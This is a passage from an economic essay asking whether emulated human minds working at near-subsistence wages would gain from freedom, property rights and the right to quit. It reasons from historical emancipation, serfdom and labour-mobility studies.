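
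Paul David and Peter Temin made a different objection. They argued that thirty dollars' worth of pork and cloth is not equivalent to thirty dollars for a slave, because she did not choose the goods. So even if a slave and a free worker consume goods of equal value, the free worker is better off if the slave would have chosen different goods.

The claim about output has held up better. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, describe the view that slavery was productive as now generally accepted. They put the extra output of enslaved farm workers at up to 50 per cent, which is at the top of the range of estimates. They also note that enslaved and free workers in towns were more similar in productivity. Cotton is easy to weigh, so an overseer knew at the end of the day who had fallen short. Contract drafting looks more like town work, which gives some support to Hanson's view that coercion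 would be unprofitable in most emulated jobs.

### What freed people did with their freedom

After the war, many planters tried to keep gang labour going by paying wages. Hornbeck and Logan report that contracts for gang work paid roughly two and a half times what free farm labour usually earned, but few people took them. Freed people preferred to rent land or farm it for a share of the crop, even though they produced less that way. One observer wrote that they were willing to work, but determined "to work for no one but themselves".

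Some freed people who turned down a high wage probably didn't believe they would ever receive it, so the difference in pay probably reflects more than how much they hated the gangs. They had good reason for doubt. Hornbeck and Logan quote a case from Tennessee in which a planter promised two freedmen a share of the crop, then refused to pay them anything and ordered them off his land.

Freed people also worked less. Ransom and Sutch estimated that hours fell by 15 to 20 per cent for black men and by 40 to 55 per cent for black women, who spent much of the time they gained on housework and looking after their own children. Fogel and Engerman found that enslaved women had worked in the fields until the week they gave birth and gone back within a month, contrary to Fitzhugh's claim that they did little hard work. By 1880, farm output in the former slave states was about a third lower than in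 1860. Ransom and Sutch attribute this mostly to the fall in hours rather than to the destruction of the war.

Freed people kept a much larger share of this smaller output. Ransom and Sutch estimate that enslaved people on large plantations received a little over a fifth of everything the plantation produced, including the part due to land and equipment. Black sharecropping families in 1879 received a little over half.

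In Hornbeck and Logan's rounded figures, a year's labour was worth about $60 per enslaved person, counting children and the old. About $30 of this went on the person's upkeep, and the owner took the other $30. After emancipation the same person's labour was worth about $40 a year, all of which the worker received. So of the $30 that the owner used to take, about $10 became extra consumption, and about $20 was no longer produced because people worked less. If they had cared only about consumption, they could have kept producing $60 and consumed twice as much as they had under slavery.

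### Putting a price on being enslaved

Hornbeck and Logan use these figures to ask what enslavement cost the people who suffered it. Let *c* be the full yearly cost of enslavement to one person, *r* the yearly cost to the owner of having her, and *w* what she would earn if free. Owners kept buying slaves until one more of them added only *r* to output. Employers likewise hired until one more free worker added *w*. When one person becomes free, output therefore changes by *w* − *r*. The cost of producing it changes by *w* − *c*, since Hornbeck and Logan assume that a free worker's wage just makes up for the burden of the work. The total gain is

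(*w* − *r*) − (*w* − *c*) = *c* − *r*.

They set *r* at $60, which is $30 for upkeep and $30 for the yearly return on the purchase price. The value of *c* is hard to determine, and they estimate it in three ways.

The narrowest method uses only the gang wage. If people would not do gang work for less than $100, which is two and a half times $40, then *c* is at least $100. The second method adds $80 for the rest of the year, because an enslaved person's evenings and Sundays did not really belong to her. The third uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If someone would accept an added one per cent chance of dying each year for an extra one and a half years' pay, the statistical value of her life is 150 times her annual income. For a free income of $40, this is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 per cent interest.

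| How Hornbeck and Logan value a year of enslavement | Cost to each enslaved person | Gain from freeing her | Gain for all 4 million, as a share of US output in 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang wage only | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
| Gang wage plus the rest of her time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Life at 100 times a $40 income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Life at 150 times a $40 income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Life at 200 times a $40 income | $560 | $500 | 48% |
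| Life at 150 times a $130 income | $1,365 | $1,305 | 125% |

Almost all the variation comes from how they value *c*. The last row uses the average American income of $130 to value an enslaved person's life, instead of what a poor free farm worker earned, which alone more than triples the cost. Hornbeck and Logan use $420 as their baseline. They argue that many people risked death to escape, and that some former slaves spoke of preferring death to going back. They accept that the figure could be too high or too low.

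The baseline seems to me too uncertain to carry much weight, but the direction of the result does not depend on it.

 Even the gang wage alone puts the cost to the enslaved above what their owners got out of them.

These totals also understate what freed people gained. DeLong (2023) points out in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?* that the total is what former slaves gained minus what former owners lost. In the baseline case, each freed person gains $390 a year and the owner loses $30, which leaves the $360 in the table.

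For emulations, the most useful part of the analysis is that *c* has no fixed connection to the owner's profit. Hornbeck and Logan imagine slaves who receive everything they produce, so that their owners make nothing and nobody would pay to own them. These slaves could still be much worse off than free workers, because someone would be forcing them to live and work in ways that did them more harm than what they received could make up for. In reality, small children and old people had little or no market value, but emancipation was still worth a great deal to them. An emulation whose work only covers her running cost would also be worthless to a buyer, but we couldn't infer from this how much being owned would harm her.

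Hornbeck and Logan assume that a free worker's wage makes up for the burden of her work because she accepted the job voluntarily. Fitzhugh would have rejected that assumption, because he thought hunger forced her to accept. Their formula can't settle the dispute because it depends on the assumption. The choices freed people made are better evidence against him. They were poor and needed work, but most of them still refused to work in gangs.

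Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, use a model of the whole American economy in 1860 to divide the gain into parts. To estimate the owners' share, they compare what army forts paid for free and enslaved men in the same jobs. The army paid owners 18 per cent less than it paid free men, because it also covered the enslaved men's subsistence. Allen, Chen and Naidu therefore infer that owners took 82 per cent of what the work was worth, a much larger share than Ransom and Sutch's figure of half.

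They then free the model's enslaved workers in stages. Letting them choose how much to work is worth as much to them as a 361 per cent rise in wages. Letting them also keep their pay is worth a further 81 per cent, and letting them choose their job and where they live is worth another 55 per cent. These gains compound, so together they are worth as much as multiplying wages by about 13 (4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55 ≈ 12.9). Allen and colleagues treat this total as a lower bound because the model leaves out violence and humiliation. But the model lets freed people move north and change trades more easily than they could after the war, when Southern states passed laws to keep them from leaving their employers.

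### Russia's serfs

In Russia, emancipation seems to have raised output. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares provinces where most peasants had been serfs with provinces where few had, before and after the reform of 1861. Harvests and industrial output grew faster where there had been more serfs. Young men from those provinces also grew taller, which suggests peasants were eating better.

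They think the most likely reason is that serfs had been producing less than they could. A landowner who saw a serf produce more could demand more from him the next year, so it was safer for serfs to hide what they could do. Emancipation fixed what peasants owed and removed this reason to hold back. The gains were smaller where the village commune kept redividing the land, since a family that improved its plot might then lose it.

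A skilled emulation might hide her abilities from an owner for the same reason. If so, free emulations would do more work for the same running cost, and owners would lose money. But the free workers would not stay richer for long. A Russian peasant who grew more grain could eat some of it, and his neighbours could not make copies of him. If free lawyers became more productive, copying would soon bring their pay back near running cost, and their customers would get most of the benefit.

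### Choosing the work for its own sake

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen largely accepts Fogel and Engerman's favourable figures on American slaves' incomes and life expectancy, but points out that slaves still ran away. He also cites their finding that planters could not rebuild the labour gangs by paying wages, even when they offered more than double what the workers had received as slaves. He concludes that people value the freedom to choose their employment for its own sake, as well as for what it earns them.

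Sen supports this with a thought experiment in which a central planner gives everyone exactly the goods they would have bought in a free market, through the same jobs they would have chosen. Most people would feel they had lost something. Sen distinguishes between the final outcome, which is the same in both cases, and a fuller description that includes how it came about and who decided. The two emulated lawyers differ only in how their outcome came about and who decided it.

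The gang contracts are weaker evidence for this than Sen makes them out to be. Gang work was exhausting, so a person who cared only about pay and effort might have refused it too. The refusals show that people cared about more than pay, but not whether they wanted the freedom to choose or just easier work. Douglass's account of hiring his own time is better evidence, since he preferred the arrangement even though it gave him less security and no more leisure. So is the behaviour of freed people who gave up better-paid jobs to look for relatives whom owners had sold away.

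### What an emulation at running cost could gain

Most of the material gains came out of the owner's share. Freed people could eat more and work less because they had been producing twice what it cost to keep them. An emulation who produces 100 and costs 100 to run has no such share to recover. If she works less, she can't pay for her hardware. The largest gain in Allen and colleagues' model, from choosing one's own hours, would therefore mostly disappear, along with the gain from keeping one's pay. (Their model has no minimum that a worker must earn to stay alive.)

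Freed people could also refuse gang work because planters could not easily replace them. When a third of the labour disappeared from the fields, landowners had to offer terms that people would accept. If an emulated lawyer quit over her working conditions, her employer could replace her with a copy of a lawyer who didn't mind them. She would still have the freedom to refuse that Sen values, but she might have to stop running to use it.

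Many freed families escaped gang labour by farming land for a share of the crop, which let them set their own pace even when they didn't own the land. The government considered giving each family forty acres, which Hornbeck and Logan estimate would have cost about 15 per cent of a year's national output, but never did. The nearest equivalent for an emulation would be owning her hardware. She could then stop paying rent, though she would still need money for energy and cooling, and she could not save enough to buy the hardware on subsistence pay.

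Fitzhugh's best argument, that an owner had to look after his slaves, becomes weaker as wages fall. One slaveholder wrote in 1849 that farmers could once work a slave to death and buy another, but that slaves had since become too expensive for that. High prices gave owners a reason to keep people alive. An emulation who earns nothing above her running cost has a price near zero, and a stored copy can replace her at once, so her owner would lose very little by wearing her out.

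Protection from violence and separation does not depend on a surplus in the same way. An owner could sell a husband to a plantation hundreds of miles away, and freed people spent years searching for those they had lost. Two married emulations would need no extra money to spend their few free hours together, because an hour together uses the same hardware as an hour apart. But an owner could erase one of them, or run one a thousand times faster than the other so that they could no longer talk. If both owned themselves, nobody could order either of these things, though they might still have to part if the only jobs they could find ran at different speeds.

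## Pay above running cost: how much there would be and who would keep it

In the comparison with freed Americans, the emulation earned exactly her running cost. Hanson doesn't make that extreme assumption. He estimates that almost all wages would end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If so, a worker who costs 100 to run could earn up to 400. Her legal status might determine whether she or someone else kept whatever she earned above 100.

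### One per cent or fifty

Hanson's factor of four applies to the stage when about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. He also writes that emulations would usually fill jobs worth "a few times" their hardware cost. A commenter on Overcoming Bias recalls a figure of about double from the book's chapter on labour.

In a 2016 review of Hanson's book, the blogger Peter McCluskey asked whether wages "somewhat close to subsistence levels" meant 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. He thought Hanson was hinting at 50 per cent, and he worried that short summaries of the book would leave out this distinction. He also thought these workers could just as well be described as rich people with high living expenses.

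The size of the margin also determines whether anyone would want to own emulations. With the earlier figures for enforcement and interest, a worker whose output sells for 150 would be worth 470 to an owner, while one whose output sells for 101 would lose the owner money. So the claims that ownership would be unprofitable and that freedom would bring a worker no money both depend on McCluskey's lower figure. At his higher figure, owning a worker would be worth a lot, both to the worker herself and to other people.

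Some of the range up to 400 would not be spare money, though, because Hanson compares wages with hardware and utilities only, and the difference also has to cover training and marketing. The amount left over also depends on whether the comparison is per day or per hour of work. If "double" means double per working hour, an em who works twelve hours out of twenty-four would have nothing left, because her wages also have to cover the hours she rests.

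### Scarce skill and the cost of training

In his io9 interview, on Gizmodo, Hanson gives a formula for the wage in each type of job:

wage = *H* + *T*/*N* + *x*.

*H* is the cost of an em's hardware, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *N* is the number of trained copies, and *x* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete.

Suppose a contract lawyer costs 100 a year to run and 5,000 to train. If the trade needs only ten copies of her, each has to bring in 500 above her running cost to repay the training, or 10 a year over a fifty-year career, ignoring interest. If it needs a thousand copies, each has to bring in only 0.1 a year above running cost. Hanson's 1994 essay compares this with software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so its makers charge well above the cost of one more copy. Wages could therefore stay noticeably above running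 cost in small, specialised trades. But the extra money repays the cost of training, so the worker would keep it only if she had paid for the training herself.

She could also earn more by being better at her job than anyone else. In Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimates how much more by assuming that employers can choose among ten billion people whose ability follows a normal distribution. On average, the best person would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and 0.147 of a standard deviation ahead of the second best. From the spread of wages today, Hanson infers that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median.

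If each standard deviation multiplies productivity by the same amount, that amount is about 1.26, because 1.26<sup>6.4</sup> ≈ 4.4. The lead of 0.147 standard deviations then raises productivity by about 3.5 per cent. An employer would pay at most that much more for the best clan than for the second best.

Hanson converts this into free time. In a 70-hour week, the best workers could take about 20 extra minutes a day and still match the second best. He thinks this is an underestimate. If the top clans' incomes were spaced like the fortunes of the world's five richest people, each about 10 per cent richer than the next, the best workers could take an extra hour a day. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes and the second best 10. He settles on two to six minutes for every hour worked, a margin of roughly 3 to 10 per cent. Since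 he expects almost all ems to be the best at their jobs, he treats this as the typical em's leisure.

These figures support neither of McCluskey's alternatives. They also depend on the best lawyer's copies not undercutting one another, which would be hard to ensure. Her copies are closer rivals to her than the second-best clan is, because they are exactly as good as she is. If they undercut one another, the 3.5 per cent goes to their customers.

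### Clans that hold up the price

To prevent this, a clan would have to stop its members from copying themselves freely or from accepting low pay. In a 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, he describes a contract under which the clan pays for a member's training and marketing in return for a fraction of her wages. She may spin off a copy to take a new job only if the copy will pay that fraction too, so no copy can agree to work for bare subsistence.

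One commenter doubts that such a contract could hold. A member who can't find work at the clan's price and is about to run out of money would rather break the contract than stop running. The clan has nothing worse to threaten her with, short of paying for hardware on which to torture her. If she takes a job at a lower wage, copies of her can soon fill the whole trade, so one defector is enough to end the margin for everybody.

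Hanson replies that clans without these contracts couldn't recover their fixed costs and would go bankrupt. That gives clans a reason to want the contracts, but not a way to enforce them against someone with nothing to lose. Pursuing the employer might work better. A court could fine a firm for hiring a copy in breach of her clan's contract, much as it might fine a firm for using unlicensed software, and the firm would have money to pay the fine. The margin would then be safe wherever such courts had authority, but would disappear wherever employers could hire defectors without being caught.

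If the contracts did hold, a self-owned worker's surplus would come from a rule that stopped her from selling her labour as cheaply as she liked. An owner who held every copy of the best lawyer could restrict the supply just as well, without anyone's consent. So a clan's power over prices can create a surplus whether or not its members are free, but their freedom affects who receives it.

Even in a free clan, the surplus may not go to the worker. Another commenter points out that whoever controls the clan decides how to spend its share, and asks why they would spend it on her leisure. Hanson answers that a clan is the best case for member control, because its members are so similar. The commenter thinks their interests could still diverge sharply. If the clan needed to learn a new technology, the cheapest method might be to train one member, switch off all the others, and make new copies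 of the trained one. Members who had an equal say and wanted to go on living would refuse, so the most efficient clans might be those that didn't give them an equal say. Hanson accepts that it isn't obvious how clans would spend a surplus, and says he was calculating only how much they could spend.

An example from one of Hanson's talks suggests that how pay above running cost is divided could matter more than how much there is. Whenever an emulated plumber is ready for work, he splits into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one goes on to the next day. After twenty years of this, the plumber remembers working only two hours a day.

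The thousand copies work 2,000 hours in total, and the one who continues spends another 22 hours at leisure, which adds 1.1 per cent to the hardware bill. Split evenly, that margin would buy each copy about a minute of leisure, but it can give one copy a very easy life if he gets all of it. The other 999 each end after two hours of work. They may not mind, since Hanson expects ems to see this as forgetting an afternoon, not as dying. But the right to keep their earnings is worth little to them if they won't be there to spend the money, unless they care about the copy who will.

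### Loans to pay for one's own creation

Many new copies would start in debt to whoever paid for their hardware, and Hanson thinks a big fraction of emulations' wages could go to repaying such loans. A copy could pay off her loan only if her surplus exceeded the interest.

Suppose she runs at human speed and borrows 100, a year's running cost, at 10 per cent. The interest is 10 a year, so a surplus of 10 or less never reduces the debt. If her surplus *s* is larger and she pays all of it to the lender, she repays the loan in −ln(1 − 10/*s*)/ln(1.1) years.

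| Yearly wage | Surplus | Time to repay 100 at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | never |
| 103 | 3 | never |
| 110 | 10 | never |
| 112 | 12 | 19 years |
| 150 | 50 | 2 years and 4 months |
| 400 | 300 | about 4 months |

A lender might never require her to repay the principal, as long as she kept paying the interest. With a surplus of 3, she could pay interest on a loan of 30 forever. She would legally own herself, but all her pay above running cost would go to someone else, just as it would if she had an owner. Competition would push new copies toward this position, because lenders would keep financing them until wages barely covered the payments.

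However, the table overstates how hard it would be for fast workers to repay their debts. Interest builds up over calendar time, and Hanson's best guess is that a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a fifty-year career takes 18 days, so hardly any interest would build up. A worker with a surplus of only 3 for each year she experiences could then repay a debt of 100 in about 33 subjective years. If interest rates rose to match an economy that doubled every month, repayment would take about 39. In both cases she could pay off the debt within her career, although doing so would take most of it.

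The copy in the table who earns 112 clears her debt after 19 years. Newer copies in her trade still have loans to repay, so the wage may well stay high enough to cover their payments, and she would then keep the 12 a year that used to go to her lender. An owned worker with the same earnings would never keep any of it, because there is no balance she could pay off to end her owner's claim. If her work became more valuable, her owner could also take the increase, while a lender could claim only what the contract allowed.

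This difference depends on the terms of the loan. Hanson mentions that the loan might be more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. An investor entitled to a share of everything a copy ever earned would have much the same claim on her income as an owner, though not on the rest of her life. Hanson also suggests lending to a whole family of copies at once, or refusing credit to anyone whose family includes a deliberate defaulter. Both would discourage copies from deliberately defaulting, but a copy who had repaid her own share might still suffer if others defaulted.

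Proposals to give AI systems property rights raise the same question of how investors get their money back. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive argues that AIs with rights could demand wages, so a company would recover its training and running costs only if its AIs chose to pay. Companies would then have a commercial reason to train AIs that wanted to pay. Investors in emulations couldn't design a mind to order, but they could choose to scan people whose emulations would gladly hand over everything they earned above their running cost. Those emulations would own nothing, even though they had property rights. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. According to guive, their argument assumes that AIs would want to buy human labour, and his doesn't. To buy it, AIs would have to keep some income above their running cost.

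### Landlords and tax collectors

Clans and lenders take their share out of a worker's wages, while the owners of hardware, land and energy can reduce the surplus before it reaches her by charging more for what she needs to run. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies reasoning much like Domar's about crowded land to an economy where machines can do all human work. The scarce input could be anything essential that investment can't quickly expand, and its owners would gain as wages fell. If hardware were easy to manufacture but land or cooling were scarce, hardware rents would stay low and the landowners would do well.

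Governments might want a share too. In his 1994 essay, Hanson recommends taxing emulations and their copies instead of banning them, and giving the money to humans who would otherwise lose out. He admits in a footnote that, on a per-copy basis, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

None of these claims requires anyone to own the worker, so a free emulation could easily end up with nothing. But each claim has a limit: the lender can collect only what the worker owes, the clan only its agreed fraction, and the landlord only the market rent. An owner could take whatever remained after all of them had been paid.

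### What one per cent could buy in retirement

A worker who did keep a small surplus would have good reason to save it. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. She could save money in retirement by running more slowly. Hanson says in his talk that retiring at 1 per cent of her working speed would cost 1 per cent as much.

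Suppose it now costs 1 unit to run a worker at human speed for a calendar year. A worker who runs at a thousand times human speed for ten subjective years finishes in under four calendar days, at a cost of 10 units. If she has saved a surplus of 1 per cent of that cost, or 0.1 units, it would pay for about five more weeks of experience, without interest.

Slowing down would let her see more of the future, but it would not give her more time as she experiences it. At 1/200 of human speed, her savings would last twenty calendar years, which would still feel like five weeks to her.

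The return on her savings could give her a longer life. At 5 per cent a year, 0.1 earns 0.005, which pays for running at 1/200 of human speed indefinitely. She would experience a little under two days each year without spending her capital. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might, and her savings grew at the same rate, her annual return would be 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 times her capital. On 0.1, that is about 0.83 a year, so she could run at about 0.83 of human speed and still have her 0.1.

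That would be a generous pension for someone who had saved 1 per cent. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, during which she would experience between ten and twenty months. What happened to her afterwards would depend on what came next, which he doesn't try to predict.

The calculation assumes that her savings buy more hardware as they grow. Readers of Econlib (2016) disagreed about whether monthly doubling made sense. One found it perfectly reasonable, because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a connected piece of land. Another joked that national income could triple every day if ems sold poetry to one another. Growth from such sales would not help a retiree who needed computing time.

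It also assumes that hardware prices are stable and that storage costs nothing extra. If hardware became cheaper, the same savings would buy more running time, which would favour savers over workers. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices, so cheaper computers may not leave workers with any more to spare. A fixed storage fee would hurt the slowest retirees most. At a 5 per cent return, an annual fee of half a per cent of the yearly cost of running at human speed would take their entire income.

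The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will take her savings or switch her off. Hanson warns that instability in em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live, and that companies that promise to look after them may not do so. A retiree running at 1/200 of human speed would experience a month as less than four hours, so her provider could go bankrupt and sell its hardware before she noticed.

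Slow retirement gives her more experience, on average, than spending everything at once only if the yearly return on her savings, *r*, is greater than the constant yearly risk of losing everything, *h*. Spending savings *S* at once gives her *S* of experience. Living off the return gives her *rS* each year for an average of 1/*h* years, or *rS*/*h* in total. With a 5 per cent return and a 5 per cent risk, she can expect the same five weeks either way. If her savings doubled every month, slow retirement would be worthwhile unless she expected to lose everything within about six weeks.

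### The right to hold property

A reader of Econlib (2011) asked mockingly, "What is the difference between a rich and poor robot?", and wondered whether the rich ones would have their metal shined every day. An emulation with enough money could keep running without having to find a customer, and could decide for herself how to spend her time.

The right to hold property would let her build up that money from a very small margin. If she earned exactly her running cost, the right would protect only what other people gave her, such as a starting sum from the person she was copied from. With a margin of 1 per cent, the right would be worth at least five weeks of life after a ten-year career, and possibly much more. It would be worth most to workers who had repaid their loans, kept some of what their clans collected and found a safe place to invest.

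An owned worker with the same career would produce the same 0.1. Her owner might have promised her a retirement as a reward for good work, and might keep his word so that his other workers would keep believing his promises. But the 0.1 would belong to him, and once she was too old to compete, he could keep nearly all of it by erasing her instead of spending it on her retirement.

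## What the right to quit is worth when every job pays the same

A worker with no savings can still quit, and people value that right partly because another employer might pay more. But if copying has pushed every offer down to the cost of running an emulation, no other employer will pay more. An emulation who quits would give up familiar work and colleagues for the same 100 a year, so she would do it only to get away from something other than low pay.

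### What an employer would change to keep her

Suppose the contract lawyer's manager insults her every morning, which earns the firm nothing. If she quits, her replacement will need a little under two days to read her files, which costs the firm 0.5 when a year of work costs 100. The firm can avoid that cost by telling the manager to stop. If she instead asked for an extra hour of rest in each twelve-hour workday, the firm would lose a twelfth of her output, worth 8.5 a year at the earlier price of 102, so it would rather replace her for 0.5.

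The threat of quitting can therefore protect an emulated worker from harms that cost the employer little to avoid, such as insults, pointless rules and managers who are careless with other people's minds, but it can't get her anything that would cost the employer more than replacing her.

If a colleague who already knows the files agrees to be copied, the cost of replacing her falls from 0.5 to almost nothing. But the newcomer would probably dislike the insults too and leave. If each replacement cost 0.5 and left after a month, the firm would lose 6 a year. The firm could look for people who don't mind insults, and after enough rounds of copying it would find them. That might end most of the harm from insults as well as the departures. But a manager who loses people's backups would still be dangerous to workers who didn't mind him.

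An owner who wants only profit has no reason to insult his workers. But if he or one of his managers enjoys insulting them, he won't lose any workers over it, because they can't quit. An employer who allows the same treatment will lose some of his.

Thin margins also make employers vulnerable. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most em work, and many of their tasks to take about an hour as they experience it. If a spur walks out in the last minute, someone has to run another copy for the whole hour. A firm whose income is 2 per cent above its costs would lose money if spurs abandoned more than about one task in fifty this way. (That assumes the firm pays for the wasted hour. If the spur's clan has agreed to pay, the firm has less reason to care.)

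### How employers gain power over people who can leave

Even a worker who is free to leave may have reasons to stay, and an employer can exploit them. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure an employer's power over wages by how many workers it would lose if it paid less. Roughly, η is the percentage of its workforce that a firm loses when it alone cuts pay by one per cent. Under perfect competition η is infinite, because everyone leaves at the first cut. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workers. The rest stay, perhaps because they like the job or don't know of a better one. If nothing else constrains the firm, its most profitable wage is

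wage = η/(1 + η) × what one more worker adds to revenue.

Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. At the median, workers would get two thirds of the value they add. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a firm can have the power to pay workers less than the value they add even when it has many rivals.

This power works through the right to quit. An employer of free workers has to consider who would leave at which wage, which a slave owner doesn't. Because the workers decide one by one, the employer can lose the few who leave easily and underpay the many who don't. Naidu and Carr (2022) call this power, which η measures, "pervasive monopsony power" in their article *If You Don't Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?* The right to quit therefore doesn't guarantee workers the full value of their work, though this doesn't mean they would do better without the right.

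For emulations paid subsistence wages, running costs would act like a minimum wage. Nobody could employ the lawyer for 99, because that wouldn't cover her hardware. Caldwell and colleagues note that a firm still has power over wages even when a binding minimum wage may prevent it from using that power. An employer who can't pay the lawyer less could still treat her somewhat worse than other firms would, and she would put up with it as long as leaving would be worse for her.

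In trades that need many similar workers, Hanson expects whole teams to begin together, end or retire together, and socialise mostly among themselves, so a worker who quit would lose nearly all her friends at once. He also expects em firms to be larger than ours and to hold bigger shares of their markets, which would leave her fewer employers to choose from. She would have one advantage over a human worker, because she could watch older copies of herself in various jobs and see how each had turned out.

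### Migrants in the Emirates and servants in Britain

In January 2011 the United Arab Emirates began letting migrant workers change employers without a certificate from their current employer once their contracts expired, though not before. Before the reform, a worker whose contract had expired and who couldn't get the certificate had to sign up again with the same firm or leave the country for at least six months. One employer complained to a newspaper that firms "used to have control over" their workers and would now lose it.

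Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, studied how the reform affected pay. They matched the monthly payroll records of 427,265 workers at 20,366 firms, from January 2009 to October 2012, with government contract records. Contracts normally lasted three years, so whether one expired just before or just after the reform depended on when the worker had signed it, long before anyone knew the reform was coming. This let them compare similar workers who could and couldn't use the new right.

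Workers whose contracts expired after the reform earned over 10 per cent more in real terms. The monthly rate at which workers changed firms at the end of a contract more than doubled, but stayed below one per cent. Firms kept more of their workers than before, because workers became about 4 percentage points less likely to leave the country when their contracts ended. Employers seem to have raised pay because workers could change firms, and most workers then had no need to do so.

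Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms paid these migrants about 56 per cent of what they added to output before the reform, and that the reform raised this share to as much as 73 per cent. In the formula above, those shares correspond to η values of about 1.3 and 2.7. In a simplified version of their model, the change is equivalent to the number of firms bidding for each worker rising from one to about two.

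The lawyer earns 100 for work that sells for 102, so she already gets 98 per cent of what she produces. A perfect right to change employers could raise her pay by only 2. The reform helped migrants so much because their employers were keeping a large surplus.

Employers in the Emirates could also draw on a vast supply of poor people abroad, much as an emulation's employer could draw on copies. Naidu and colleagues consider whether firms would have replaced workers who became more expensive, and in their model firms don't. Before the reform, a firm could keep more of its workers only by raising pay for all of them, so it let some go to hold pay down. Once firms compete for the same workers, letting some go saves each firm much less, so it keeps more of them and needs fewer newcomers. But the model also assumes that a firm must offer more to attract more newcomers. An emulation's employer might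 get any number of copies at the same running cost, so the result may not carry over.

The reform also led firms to hire fewer new migrants and pay them less at first, perhaps partly because newcomers could now expect better pay later. Similarly, better exit rights for existing emulations might mean fewer or worse jobs for new copies. The study by Naidu and colleagues supports the claim that an unused threat can change an employer's behaviour. But its payroll data don't record hours, and it didn't measure how managers treated people, so it doesn't test whether the threat stops insults.

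Naidu and Yuchtman write in *How Green Was My Valley?* (2009) that from 1351 to 1875, a British employee who broke a contract committed a crime, and a court could fine or imprison him. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2011), they used changes in the prices of goods to test when nineteenth-century employers used this law to keep workers. Prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, when other employers would have been most eager to hire. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and wages in general followed changes in demand more closely.

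Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the law also helped workers by letting them commit to contracts with lower but steadier pay. An employer who promises to keep wages up in bad years expects to get his money back in good ones, and he can't if his workers leave whenever someone else offers more.

Steady pay would matter even more to an emulation. Suppose the lawyer's work sells for 95 in bad years and 109 in good ones. A firm that could stop her from quitting might pay her 101 every year and keep 1 on average. If she can quit, she will leave for 109 in the first good year, so no firm will pay her 101 in the bad ones. She then earns 95 in a bad year, when she owes 100. A British miner could get through a bad year by eating less. The lawyer can run more slowly to reduce what she owes, but if her income falls in the same proportion, she is still short. Her right to quit could therefore deprive her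 of insurance she badly needs, unless she has some other way to survive a bad year.

### Four ways to leave

An emulation might leave her job for another employer or a slower life, retire, or end her own run. Even if the law permitted all of these, she might be unable to do them.

To change employers, an emulated worker needs a vacancy, hardware to run on, and an up-to-date record of her mind, which may be on her old employer's machines. She also needs to move quickly, because at a thousand times human speed she experiences almost three years in one calendar day. If her new job starts a day after the old one ends, she must either pay to keep running for those years or spend the day paused.

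If an emulated worker slows down, her output falls along with her running cost, so she still has to work the same share of her waking hours. Her savings would last longer in calendar time, so she could wait longer for a better offer, provided someone rents hardware in small enough amounts. But she would be cut off from her friends. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, so if she moved down one level, her old friends would seem to talk eight times too fast. He also expects workers slower than a thousand times human speed to find their jobs changing before their careers are over. The longer she lived slowly, the harder it would be to return to her trade.

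Retirement is the only one of these options that would let her go on living without working for anyone. It would protect her against harms that every employer in the trade inflicts, which changing jobs can't do. But it requires savings or a patron, and someone trustworthy to keep her running, so a worker who has never earned more than her running cost couldn't threaten to retire.

Hanson also expects emulations usually to have a right to end their own lives. Exercising this right costs nothing, so poverty wouldn't take it away. But Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If an em's employer held those copies and could restart them, he would lose about five minutes of work when she died, worth roughly 0.001. The right would be effective only if she could also decide what happened to every stored version of herself.

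With that control, it would give her serious protection, since nobody could trap her in an existence that she found worse than none. It wouldn't do much to improve an ordinary bad job, because her employer could replace her as he would if she had resigned. Her survival also wouldn't show that he treated her well, since people go on living for friends, for a spouse or out of fear, and emulations copied from people would presumably do the same.

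### Unemployment without hunger

An emulation without a job could pause, and then her only expense would be storage, whereas a human without a job still has to eat. If cost stays proportional to speed over the whole range of speeds that Hanson expects, storing her costs at most about a millionth of what it costs to run her at human speed, so the money needed to run her for an hour at that speed would store her for more than a century.

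Pausing would give her the insurance that the British miner got only by giving up his freedom to quit. In a year when her work sold for 95, she could stop until the price recovered, without experiencing the wait. But if her friends run at a thousand times human speed, they would live through nineteen years during a one-week pause. She would wake with skills nineteen years out of date, among people who might have forgotten her.

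She also couldn't look for work while paused, so someone else, such as her clan, a spouse or a commercial agent, would have to find her a job and wake her up. If nobody did, she would stay paused forever. She wouldn't suffer, but she would lose as much of her life as if someone had erased her.

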